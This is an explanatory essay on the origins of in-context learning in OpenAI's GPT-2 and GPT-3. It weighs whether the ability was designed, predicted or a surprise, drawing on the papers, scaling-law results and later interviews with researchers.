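# In-context learning in GPT-2 and GPT-3: was it designed, expected or discovered?

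## What in-context learning is and how GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained

In-context learning is a language model's ability to get better at a task because of what is in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to each piece of text that could come next. The prompt is the text that a user gives it to continue, and the weights (or parameters) are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named the ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented OpenAI's model GPT-3. Someone who showed GPT-3 a few English sentences with their French translations could get a translation of the next sentence, although OpenAI had not set up any training in the use of such examples. A year earlier, OpenAI had relied on the same ability in two tests of a smaller model, GPT-2, without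 remarking on it. Accounts of where the ability came from differ, and much of the disagreement is about how the training worked.

### Predicting the next token

GPT-2 and GPT-3 both learned from a single exercise, which OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) puts in a few words: predict the next word, given all the words before it. Strictly, the models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper of 2019, start from a standard rule of probability. The probability of a whole text x, made up of tokens s₁ to sₙ, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

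p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model reads "the red house" and gives the three words probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.1 as it comes to them. The probability of the phrase is then 0.00005. Products like this shrink towards zero very fast, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and then average over the tokens. The result is the log loss:

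log loss = −(1/n) × [log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + … + log p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)]

With natural logarithms, the phrase above has a log loss of about 3.3. A token the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, one it gave 0.5 adds 0.69, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. In training, a program takes a passage from a large collection of text, computes the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next passage. No human has to label anything, because the text already contains the correct next token at every step.

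The formula has no term for translation, summarising, answering questions or learning from examples. Brown and colleagues list as one of GPT-3's limitations that the objective "weights every token equally", so a comma counts for as much as the word that determines the meaning of a translation.

*Transformers in Language*, a Stanford lecture in which an OpenAI researcher went through the history of the GPT models, uses a mystery novel to illustrate why predicting the next token might teach a model more than fluent prose. To do really well at predicting the token that follows a phrase like "the culprit was" near the end, a model needs to have followed the plot. The lecturer acknowledged that arguments of this kind rest on intuition. The guarantees of ordinary supervised training no longer hold when a model is trained on one objective and its users care about another.

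The GPT-2 paper gives a more precise version of this argument. Suppose a text contains an English sentence followed by its French translation. A translation system is trained to lower its loss on the French tokens, while a language model is trained to lower its loss on all the tokens, including the French ones. A model that reached the lowest possible loss on the whole sequence would also have reached the lowest possible loss on the French part, so it would translate as well as the translations in the text allow. Radford and colleagues call this setting "slightly toy". Real training stops well short of the minimum, and in their preliminary experiments large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than under explicit supervision. Ordinary web pages are also much less orderly than a list of sentence pairs, though they do contain some pairs. For example, Radford and colleagues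 found a French patent notice in GPT-2's training text, "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement", followed by its English translation.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

In 2018, language models were normally adapted to a task by fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled examples of that task. To make an English-to-French translator, an engineer would collect English sentences with correct French translations, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands by Brown and colleagues' estimate. The engineer would feed the model an English sentence, measure the probability it gave to the correct French one, adjust the weights to raise it, and repeat. This produced a new set of weights that was good at translation. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, the engineer would start again from the original weights with a different dataset.

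GPT-1, OpenAI's first model in the series, followed this plan. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues describe two training stages with separate objectives. The first is next-token prediction on a large body of text. The second uses labelled examples, each a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₘ with a correct label y, and maximises the sum of log P(y | x₁, …, xₘ). For this stage they added a small output layer with new weights for each task. They also found it useful to keep training on the first objective during the second stage, at half the weight. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another, but not translation. Their datasets ranged from about 2,500 to about 550,000 examples. The fine-tuned model beat the best earlier results on 9 of the 12. OpenAI presented GPT-1 as building on earlier systems that had combined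 pre-training on plain text with supervised fine-tuning.

Prompting leaves the weights alone. In the GPT-2 translation test, Radford and colleagues put pairs of sentences into the prompt in the format "english sentence = french sentence", and then a last English sentence with an equals sign and nothing after it. A short prompt of this kind might look as follows:

```
The house is small. = La maison est petite.
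I am hungry. = J'ai faim.
Where is the station? =
```

The model then continues the prompt as it would any other text. It predicts each token from everything before it, so after two lines in which French follows the equals sign, a good predictor gives French words a high probability after the next equals sign. If it has also picked up the relation between the two halves of a line, it gives the highest probability to French words that mean "Where is the station?" Radford and colleagues took the most probable token at each step and used the first generated sentence as the translation. The results were poor compared with those of dedicated translation systems, but the procedure needed no further training or changes to the model's weights.

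A demonstration is a worked example in the prompt that includes both the input and the output. The lines about the house and about being hungry are two demonstrations of English-to-French translation. Fine-tuning could use the same lines as training data, and they would then leave a lasting change in the model's weights. When they appear in a prompt, they affect only the continuation of that prompt, so the user has to supply them again in a new one.

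Prompting appealed to OpenAI partly for practical reasons. Brown and colleagues point out that large labelled datasets are hard to collect for many useful tasks, such as critiquing a short story, and that a big model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can come to rely on accidental patterns in it. They add that people usually need only an instruction or a couple of examples to do a new task.

### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot

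Brown and colleagues sorted GPT-3's prompts by the number of demonstrations they contained. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction in ordinary language. A one-shot prompt has a description of the task and one demonstration. A few-shot prompt has several demonstrations, as many as fit in the model's context window, which was between 10 and 100 in most of the GPT-3 tests. The researchers usually drew these demonstrations at random from the task's training set. They called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may not be able to tell from an instruction what format is wanted. For example, someone asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash may not know which columns to include.

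For translation, GPT-3's one-shot and few-shot prompts kept the equals sign used with GPT-2. The few-shot prompts contained 64 example pairs, up to a page or two of text. The translations were scored in BLEU, which measures how far their word sequences overlap with those in a reference translation. From English to French, GPT-3 scored 25.2 zero-shot, 28.3 one-shot and 32.6 few-shot, while the best supervised system scored 45.6. From French to English, GPT-3 scored 21.2, 33.7 and 39.2. The zero-shot prompts asked a question ("What is the French translation of …") instead of using the equals sign, so the gain from zero-shot to one-shot may partly reflect the change in format. The one-shot and few-shot prompts had the same format and the model's weights did not change, so the gain of 4 to 6 points between them is a fairly clean measure of in-context learning.

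Older papers use these words differently. Radford and colleagues described all of GPT-2's results as zero-shot, including the translation test and a question-answering test, which both had examples in the prompt. They meant that the weights had not changed. Both tests were few-shot by the later definitions, so anyone trying to date the ability by searching the GPT-2 paper for "few-shot" will miss them. Brown and colleagues noted the ambiguity and chose new terms because of it.

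Brown and colleagues took the new terms from meta-learning, the study of systems that train on many tasks so that they can learn new ones quickly. Meta-learning has an outer loop and an inner loop. In a language model, the outer loop is training, in which the weights change slowly over billions of tokens. The inner loop runs inside the trained model each time it reads a prompt and infers from the text so far what kind of text should come next. Brown and colleagues call this inner loop "in-context learning". Designers of earlier meta-learning systems built both loops on purpose, but OpenAI programmed only the outer one. Brown and colleagues left open what happens in the inner loop, so their terms cover both a model that learns to translate from the 64 pairs and one that could already translate and used the pairs only to identify the task.

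### Three models, one method

| | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2018 | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | BooksCorpus: over 7,000 unpublished books | WebText: about 8 million web pages, 40 GB | Filtered Common Crawl (a large archive of web pages), an enlarged WebText, two collections of books, English Wikipedia |
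| Context window | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Main way of testing | Fine-tuning | Prompting | Prompting with zero, one or several demonstrations |

All three models are transformers, a type of neural network, and OpenAI changed only details of the design from one to the next. Brown and colleagues say they used GPT-2's method with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 60 per cent of them from Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues sampled the sources they thought better more heavily than their size alone would justify, so training covered Wikipedia about three times but less than half of the Common Crawl text. About 7 per cent of the words were in languages other than English.

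The context window, the most text a model can take into account at once, limits how many examples a few-shot prompt can include. Sixty-four sentence pairs fit into 2,048 tokens only if they average at most 32 tokens each. GPT-1's window would have held 16 pairs of that length, with no room for the sentence to be translated.

### What "nobody designed for it" can mean

The common claim that nobody designed GPT-3 for in-context learning could mean that no part of the training aimed at the ability, that nobody expected it to appear, or that nobody knew how strong it would be. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a long survey from Stanford University, combines the first two meanings when it calls in-context learning "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". Its definition of emergence requires only that a behaviour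 be "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", which can be true of something that somebody predicted years before.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained with the same log loss throughout, with no separate objective for in-context learning. It is less clear that the data was chosen without this ability in mind, because Radford and colleagues wanted WebText to be large and varied "in order to collect natural language demonstrations of tasks". How strong the ability would be is a separate question. A researcher in 2019 could have been sure that a larger GPT-2 would translate better from examples without knowing whether 64 examples would bring it to 15 BLEU or to 33.

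There are three views of how in-context learning came about. The first is that it was a surprise, because OpenAI trained its models to predict text and only found out afterwards that they could learn a task from a prompt. The second is that OpenAI had predicted it and built GPT-3 to test the prediction. The third is that GPT-3 was a large example of something already known, because meta-learning research had described how a network trained on enough different tasks can learn new ones without changing its weights.

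## The case that the ability was a surprise

The best evidence that in-context learning surprised OpenAI is how little attention the GPT-2 paper gave it. Radford and colleagues put worked examples into the prompts for two of their tests, explained each decision in a sentence, and reported no check of how much difference the examples made. If they had set out to build a system that learns from examples, they would probably have counted the examples, removed some and reported how the scores changed.

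### GPT-2's four tests

Radford and colleagues trained four models, ranging from 117 million parameters to 1.5 billion for the largest, GPT-2. They tested the models on reading comprehension, summarisation, translation and question answering, and plotted the scores against model size in a chart labelled "zero-shot". The prompts varied a good deal between tasks.

Radford and colleagues tested reading comprehension with CoQA, a dataset of conversations in which one person asks another questions about a document. The prompt contained the document, the conversation so far, and "A:" to mark the place for the next answer. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answers. Three of the four baseline systems did no better, although they had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. The best supervised system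 came close to the human score of 89. When Radford and colleagues looked through GPT-2's answers, they found that it often relied on simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.

The GPT-2 paper does not describe adding worked examples from other documents to the CoQA prompts. But from the second question onwards, each prompt contained earlier questions and answers about the same document, which could have shown GPT-2 what an answer should look like. By the definitions in the GPT-3 paper, this is still a zero-shot test, because the earlier exchanges are part of the question. Those exchanges may also explain why demonstrations later helped GPT-3 so little on CoQA, where Brown and colleagues report scores of 81.5 F1 zero-shot and 85.0 few-shot.

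The summarisation test used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" after each article. It is short for "too long; didn't read", and people on internet forums write it before summarising a long post. GPT-2 then generated 100 tokens, and the researchers kept the first three sentences. The results read like summaries, but they often focused on the end of the article and confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. GPT-2 averaged 21.4 on ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. Three sentences picked at random from the article averaged 21.0, and the article's first three sentences averaged 31.6.

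Radford and colleagues then removed "TL;DR:" from the prompt, and the score fell by 6.4 points, to 15.0. They concluded that a few words of ordinary language can trigger a particular behaviour in a language model. The original prompt contained a hint about the task but no demonstrations, so the drop measures the effect of the hint and is not evidence about learning from examples.

The translation prompts did contain demonstrations, which were sentence pairs joined by equals signs. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English into French, slightly worse than an earlier method that translated word by word with an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 BLEU from French into English, which Radford and colleagues attributed to its much stronger command of English. That score beat several earlier systems that learned to translate without paired sentences, but the best such system scored 33.5.

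The last test used Natural Questions, a set of factual questions such as who wrote *On the Origin of Species*. GPT-2 had no document to consult and had to answer from what it had stored in its weights during training. Radford and colleagues put example questions and answers in the prompt before the new question. GPT-2 got 4.1 per cent exactly right. A program that always gave the most common answer for each type of question (who, what, where and so on) got 1.0 per cent, and the smallest of the four models did not beat it. Systems that could search through documents got between 30 and 50 per cent. GPT-2's confidence was some guide to its accuracy, as it got 63.1 per cent right on the 1 per cent of questions where it was most confident. Radford tried 100 of the questions and, according to a joking footnote, got 14 right, or 17 on a generous count.

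### Examples that nobody varied

Translation and Natural Questions were few-shot tests by the later definitions. Radford and colleagues explain that they included sentence pairs in the translation prompt to help GPT-2 "infer that this is the desired task". The question-and-answer pairs were meant to help it pick up the short answer style the dataset required. Their descriptions of the two tests do not give the number of pairs or compare different numbers of pairs.

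Such a comparison would have needed no training, only a prompt with some of the lines deleted, and Radford and colleagues had already made one like it by deleting "TL;DR:". Without it, the scores of 5, 11.5 and 4.1 have no baseline. GPT-2 might have scored much the same with a plain request to translate, or it might have scored close to zero. The GPT-2 paper therefore uses learning from examples but doesn't measure it. Radford and colleagues did vary the size of the model, by a factor of 13, and their main claim about the four tasks is that larger models did better.

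The GPT-2 paper's plans for further work also support the surprise view. The paper proposes investigating fine-tuning on two collections of language tasks, decaNLP and GLUE. OpenAI likewise said in its announcement that it expected fine-tuning to improve the results. Neither text proposes longer prompts with more examples, which became the main method of the GPT-3 paper 15 months later. This would be a strange omission if OpenAI had already seen few-shot prompting as the important result in February 2019.

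OpenAI called GPT-2's results "zero-shot", meaning only that the model had not trained on the task's data. The label helped to obscure that the prompts often contained demonstrations. Brown and colleagues corrected it in a footnote to the GPT-3 paper, where they wrote that such a method "is not truly learning from zero examples". Five of the six people who wrote the GPT-2 paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, so they were largely correcting themselves.

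In the same pages of the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues recast the 2019 GPT-2 work as an attempt at what they now call in-context learning, with results "far inferior to fine-tuning". They cite GPT-2's 4 per cent on Natural Questions and its 55 F1 on CoQA, which was by then more than 35 points behind the best system. They say their own use of the method was similar, except that they would "systematically explore different settings". OpenAI was therefore using the method more than a year before it named it and ran controlled comparisons, as one would expect if it had found the ability by accident.

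The missing comparison is also what one would expect if the GPT-2 team had taken the ability for granted. People do not put examples into a prompt unless they think the examples will help. Radford and colleagues wrote about theirs matter-of-factly, as if any good predictor of text would continue a pattern, and they seem to have regarded the pairs as a way of making a request clear. They may have underrated the ability, but that does not mean it astonished them. Low scores could also explain the missing comparison. When a model answers only 4 per cent of questions correctly, it is hard to show that ten examples work better than five. The paper also includes a hypothesis that large language models would learn to carry out tasks demonstrated in text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody had thought of it.

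### The surprise on record

In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues write that the model's performance in translating French to English "was surprising to us, since we deliberately removed non-English webpages". They had filtered those pages out of the training text, but GPT-2 could still translate some French.

To find out how, they ran a language detector over all of WebText. It found 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text, or about one part in 4,000. Earlier projects on translation without paired sentences had typically used about 500 times as much French. So Radford and colleagues were puzzled about where GPT-2's French had come from, and they looked for the answer in the training data. If they had been puzzled that a model could learn from examples in its prompt, the obvious check would have been to rerun the test without the examples.

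Even GPT-2's French translation was not a complete surprise. Radford and colleagues say they were inspired by a 2018 finding by Liu and colleagues that a model trained to write Wikipedia articles had also learned to translate names between languages.

Two other passages from February 2019 express surprise in more general terms. The GPT-2 paper concludes that large models trained on varied text begin to perform "a surprising amount of tasks" without explicit supervision. OpenAI's announcement says that the company got "surprising results" on question answering, reading comprehension, summarisation and translation "simply by prompting the trained model in the right way". The announcement comes closer to supporting the surprise view because it links the surprise to prompting. But it covers all four tasks, including the two whose prompts had no added demonstrations. OpenAI was surprised that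 a program trained to continue text could do these tasks at all without fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues later used "in-context learning" broadly enough to include a prompt with only an instruction. OpenAI did express surprise at in-context learning in that broad sense, but the 2019 texts contain no such statement about learning from examples.

OpenAI had already seen something similar in a much simpler system. The lecturer in the Stanford talk on the GPT models described work from 2017 in which researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. To their surprise, a single neuron held most of the information needed to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Its value rose in the favourable parts of a review and fell in the critical parts, although nobody had given the network any labels. The lecturer called this OpenAI's "first sign of life" for the idea that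 predicting text could teach a model something else. People who had seen this result had some reason to expect GPT-2 to learn other abilities, even if they could not have known which ones.

The strongest language comes from a press statement about the GPT-3 paper for the NeurIPS conference. In it, Brown and colleagues say that they set out to make a language model ten times larger than any before it, and that "out of this model emerged a new capability", few-shot learning. Read literally, the statement describes learning from examples as an unexpected result of building a larger model.

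However, the sentence does not fit well with the paper it describes. Brown and colleagues write that the same method had already been used with GPT-2, so the capability was not new in 2020, only much stronger. They also say that they trained GPT-3 to test whether in-context learning would improve with scale, so they were looking for it. "Emerged" may mean only that nobody had programmed the ability, which is true on every account of its history. A short text for journalists is also likely to leave out the intermediate steps in a long story. The statement shows how OpenAI was willing to have the result described, but it is weak evidence of what the researchers expected before they trained the model.

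### What participants remember

Recollections from people who worked on the models contain more about surprise than the papers do, but they date from years later, when everyone involved knew the outcome.

Dario Amodei, an author of both papers and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the clearest account in Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI* (2023), a conversation with the investor Anjney Midha. Amodei recalled giving GPT-2 five English sentences with their French translations, adding a sixth sentence in English, and getting French back. "That was crazy to us", he said, even though the translation was terrible and almost worse than looking up each word in a dictionary. Here an insider says that learning from examples was astonishing in itself. His comparison with a dictionary matches the published result, which suggests that he was remembering a real test, though he was speaking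 four and a half years later. In the same answer he said that he and his colleagues saw the bad translations as the start of something that would keep improving with scale, while other people saw only a bot that translated badly.

The Stanford lecturer, who also worked at OpenAI, remembered the translation test differently. In the lecture, the GPT-2 prompt has no example pairs, only a French sentence and a phrase introducing its English translation, which the model then supplies. This contradicts the paper and shows how easily even people at the company could leave out the examples when describing the test. The omission fits the idea that OpenAI's staff did not think the examples were the interesting part, but it fits less well with Amodei's memory that the examples were what amazed them.

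Amodei told another story about GPT-2 in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He described times when he gave the model a list of house prices and floor areas, and it continued the pattern. He said the model was in effect doing linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to a set of points. For example, if the list paired 1,000 square feet with $200,000 and 1,500 square feet with $300,000, a sensible continuation after 2,000 square feet would be about $400,000. Amodei said GPT-2's performance was "not great", but that it had never seen that exact thing before.

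If Amodei's memory is accurate, it is a better example of learning from a prompt than the translation test. GPT-2 could have learned some French in training and used the sentence pairs only to identify the task as translation, but it could only have learned the relation between these particular prices and areas from the list. The GPT-2 paper reports no similar test, so there are no prompts or scores to check. Amodei was also looking back seven years, and he told the story to support a present-day argument that training on a wide range of tasks lets a model generalise to new ones.

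His memory of the surrounding facts is also imperfect. In the 2026 interview he spoke of a document he had written in 2017, when GPT-1 "had just come out", but OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018. In Patel's earlier interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), he included translation among the things GPT-1 could do after fine-tuning, but it was not one of the tasks in the GPT-1 paper. These slips are small and easy to make, but the question of who expected what, and when, depends on details just as small.

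When Midha asked what had set GPT-3 apart from earlier models, Amodei, one of the GPT-3 paper's senior authors, said that what "really surprised" him was its ability to write Python code. He did not mention learning from examples, although few-shot learning was in the paper's title. The programs were simple, and GPT-3 could have memorised many of them, but it could also write code for new situations that did not exist anywhere on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. OpenAI had made no special effort to collect Python, which Amodei estimated made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the text they had scraped from the web. GPT-2 had surprised its makers in a similar way in 2019, by learning more French than they thought likely from a very small part of its training text.

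David Luan, another GPT-2 author, described a different kind of uncertainty in *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast. He had to demonstrate GPT-2 to Microsoft's leadership before the company invested in OpenAI, and his team had finished a slightly larger version of the model only a day or two before the flight. He had prepared examples that worked, but he knew he would have to let the executives type whatever they liked, and a behaviour that was reliable in one version might be missing from the next. The worry kept him up all night. The story is not about examples in a prompt, but it shows that the people closest to GPT-2 could not confidently predict how it would respond to new text.

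Amodei made a similar distinction in the 2023 interview with Patel. He said that the average loss of a larger model was highly predictable, sometimes to several significant figures, but that specific abilities were "very hard to predict". He compared this to the difference between predicting the climate and predicting the weather on a particular day, and gave arithmetic and programming in GPT-2 and GPT-3 as examples. He did not extend the point to language models as a whole. He said he had become convinced that they would be useful for almost everything because GPT-1 adapted to new tasks after a little fine-tuning.

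## The case that OpenAI had predicted it

In 2017, the year before GPT-1, OpenAI's researchers began writing down what they expected from next-token prediction. By 2020 they had published several hypotheses about what it would teach a model, and they presented GPT-3 as a test of the latest one. Whether they predicted in-context learning depends on how closely those hypotheses describe it and whether the researchers wrote them before they had the results.

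### Before GPT-2

The record starts in 2017, when Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 82 million Amazon reviews. They fed the network's 4,096 internal values into a simple classifier, which they trained on labelled reviews. The classifier relied heavily on one value, the "sentiment neuron". Using that value alone, they could sort IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.9 per cent using all 4,096.

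*Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's blog post about the result, says that the researchers were surprised by it and expected the same of other large networks trained to predict the next step in their input. The paper offers a possible reason. Whether a reviewer liked a product affects almost every word of the review, so a network that keeps track of this will predict the text better. Radford and colleagues still called the cause an open question.

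They also found that accuracy on Yelp reviews, which are mostly about businesses, rose by little more than one percentage point when they used ten thousand times as many labelled examples. They attributed this limit partly to the network's size and partly to its training text, since people reviewing products say little about hospitality or location. They proposed larger models and a wider mix of text, both of which GPT-2 later had.

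OpenAI's researchers sometimes expected too little. They thought it unrealistic that a model trained on books, mostly romance and fantasy, would learn to represent the exact sentiment of a review. A year later OpenAI trained GPT-1 on books like these. After fine-tuning, it classified the film reviews in a standard test with 91.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.8 per cent for the classifier built on the Amazon network.

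The GPT-1 paper turned the 2017 guess into a hypothesis about tasks. Radford and colleagues wanted to know why training on plain text helped so much with later fine-tuning. They suggested that the model learns to perform many of the tasks "in order to improve its language modeling capability". If so, it should be able to do some of them before any fine-tuning, and they devised a way of checking this for each of four tasks:

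- For sentiment, they added the word "very" to the end of a review and compared the probabilities the model gave to "positive" and "negative" as the next word.
- For multiple-choice reading questions, they chose the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, given the passage and the question.
- For ambiguous pronouns, they replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a good model should find the rest of the sentence more probable after "the trophy" than after "the suitcase".
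- For grammar, they accepted a sentence if the average log-probability of its tokens was above a threshold.

Scores on all four tasks rose steadily during training. None of the methods gave the model a worked example, so the tests did not measure learning from examples. But in 2018, before GPT-2, OpenAI had already published the idea that a model learns tasks because they help it predict text, along with some evidence for it. When OpenAI announced "surprising results" in February 2019, their extent may have been surprising, but the researchers had been looking for results of that kind.

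### GPT-2's argument

Radford and colleagues set out the reasoning in full in the GPT-2 paper, starting with a shortage of training tasks. Machine-learning systems typically need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well. For a system meant to generalise across tasks, each task with its dataset counts as one example, and the two most ambitious projects of the time had trained on 10 and 17 such examples. Researchers would have struggled to build hundreds more by hand, so Radford and colleagues looked for a source of tasks that already existed.

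The next step concerns what a general system has to compute. A system for one task estimates the probability of an output given an input:

p(output | input)

This is not enough for a system with many tasks, because the same input can call for different outputs. "The house is small" might need a French translation or a verdict on its grammar. The system therefore has to take the task into account as well:

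p(output | input, task)

Some earlier researchers had built the task into the network, for example by giving each task its own components, and others had built it into the training procedure. Radford and colleagues instead wrote the task out as text, as McCann and colleagues had done in 2018 when they trained a single model on ten tasks. A translation example becomes the instruction "translate to french", followed by an English text and a French text. Once the task, input and output are all in one sequence, p(output | input, task) is the probability of the later tokens given the earlier ones, which any language model estimates. Radford and colleagues' argument about the lowest possible loss then applies to any task that can be written this way.

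McCann and colleagues had written their sequences to present tasks, but people write web pages for other reasons. To show that ordinary pages contain tasks too, Radford and colleagues printed six passages from WebText in which French appears next to English. In one, the writer says "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and adds "[I'm not a fool]". In another, someone called Burr complains about the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A third translates a French question as "Did you go to the movies?" In each case, a model that can translate can better predict the words that follow.

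From this, OpenAI's researchers hypothesised that a large enough language model would begin to infer and perform the tasks that people demonstrate in ordinary text, because doing so would help it predict that text. They called this "our speculation". Their toy experiments had used only tasks written out neatly in sequence, so the four tests of GPT-2 were the first check on whether the hypothesis held for text from the web.

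The hypothesis also guided OpenAI's choice of training text for GPT-2, from which it hoped the model would learn tasks, though not any particular ones. An earlier project on commonsense reasoning had got its best results by selecting the web pages most similar to its test. Radford and colleagues decided against this because they wanted to "avoid making assumptions about the tasks to be performed". Instead, they collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", a rough measure of approval by other users.

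The prediction covers translation that a model learns in training and performs when a prompt asks for French, and the summaries that GPT-2 wrote after "TL;DR:". It overlaps less with few-shot learning than the GPT-2 paper's vocabulary suggests. The abstract describes future systems that "learn to perform tasks from their naturally occurring demonstrations". These demonstrations are passages in the training text, which change the model's weights, and not worked examples in a prompt, although the phrase could be read as a description of GPT-3.

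The six French passages illustrate the difference. Each contains a phrase or short exchange with its translation, and most mention French by name. None has the form of a few-shot prompt, with several pairs in a row and then a sentence to translate. The hypothesis does allow for using examples to indicate which task is wanted, and Radford and colleagues used sentence pairs that way. But the hypothesis gives no explicit reason to expect that a model could learn a task that was absent from its training data, such as applying a made-up rule for rearranging letters after being shown a few examples.

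A defender of the prediction view could extend the argument, although Radford and colleagues did not do so or design a test for the extension. The web is full of lists, tables, puzzles and exercises that set up a pattern and then continue it. Continuing a new pattern is therefore one more task that people demonstrate in text, and a good enough predictor ought to learn it like any other. The extension is natural, and nothing in the GPT-2 paper conflicts with it.

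### Scaling laws and the position of a token

The next document dates from January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and measured how the log loss changed. They found that it followed simple curves. For a model with N parameters, trained on plenty of text until it stops improving, the loss L is roughly

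L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the model's size therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.60 for one with 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. (The formula's parameter count leaves out some parameters, which matters little at these sizes.) Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for the amount of text and computation, and concluded that the best use of a large computing budget was to train a very large model and stop training well before it had finished improving.

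They also calculated where their formulas had to fail. Beyond a certain point, the curve for computation predicts a lower loss than the curve for data allows. They put this point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation and a trillion parameters, and warned that each figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. (A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.) Brown and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The model was more than a hundred times larger than any used to derive the formulas and fell within the margin of error of the point where they might break down, so the prediction of continued progress at that scale could have failed.

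Kaplan and colleagues predicted loss, though. Their result most relevant to in-context learning is in an appendix on how the loss on a token depends on its position in the context window. They found that later tokens are easier to predict, and that for a model of a given size the loss falls with position along another power law. This makes sense, since a model that has read 900 tokens of an article has seen the names, the subject and the style, while at the tenth token it has very little context.

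Kaplan and colleagues then compared models of different sizes. The larger ones had a lower loss at almost every position, and their loss fell faster early in the text. Kaplan and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models are "more efficient at detecting patterns with less contextual information". Four months later, Brown and colleagues gave one of the main charts in the GPT-3 paper the heading "Larger models make increasingly efficient use of in-context information". The two statements are nearly the same, and the January appendix is the closest thing in OpenAI's published work to a forecast of GPT-3's few-shot results.

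This finding is still some way from a prediction of in-context learning. Kaplan and colleagues measured how well models used context in ordinary web text, where most of the gain from reading further may come from knowing the topic and vocabulary. They included no tasks or demonstrations, and they did not suggest that a model could learn to translate or do arithmetic from examples. OpenAI's follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), found the same kind of curve for video, frame by frame, but not for images, where the loss is highest for the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. By contrast, the curves for model size and computation looked much the same for every kind of data. The benefit of context therefore depends on how the data is structured, and nobody could have derived it from the scaling laws for size alone.

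Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it would be important to investigate whether a lower loss led to better performance on language tasks, and they warned that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". They compared this with economic growth, which is smooth overall but doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) supports the warning. It attributes the smooth loss curve mainly to a model learning to predict different tokens at different times, and much less to how it learns any one token. Someone who knows only the overall loss therefore cannot tell when a model will learn a particular thing.

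### The hypothesis in the GPT-3 paper

In the introduction to the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues noted that the largest transformer language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion in about two years, and that each increase had improved the text they wrote, their results on tasks, or both. They added that log loss falls smoothly with scale and "correlates well with many downstream tasks". Because in-context learning requires a model to absorb many skills and tasks into its parameters, they thought it plausible that this ability "might show similarly strong gains with scale". They wrote that they trained GPT-3 to "test this hypothesis".

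This is the only published text in which OpenAI states an expectation about in-context learning under that name. OpenAI assumes, citing GPT-2, that the ability already exists, and proposes that a larger model will have more of it. The hypothesis includes no figures, but it would have been wrong if GPT-3 had gained no more from its prompts than a model a tenth of its size.

The reason Brown and colleagues gave supports only part of what they found. A model that stores more skills in its parameters should do better with or without demonstrations, because it stores those skills in the outer loop, the training that changes its weights. It doesn't follow that demonstrations will help a larger model more than a smaller one. Yet the main finding about few-shot learning was that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as the models grew. They introduced this as "one notable pattern"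 and added that it was "perhaps" a sign that larger models are better at meta-learning. If they had predicted the widening gap, they would probably have put it in the hypothesis. The appendix on token positions offered a reason to expect it, but the introduction does not use it.

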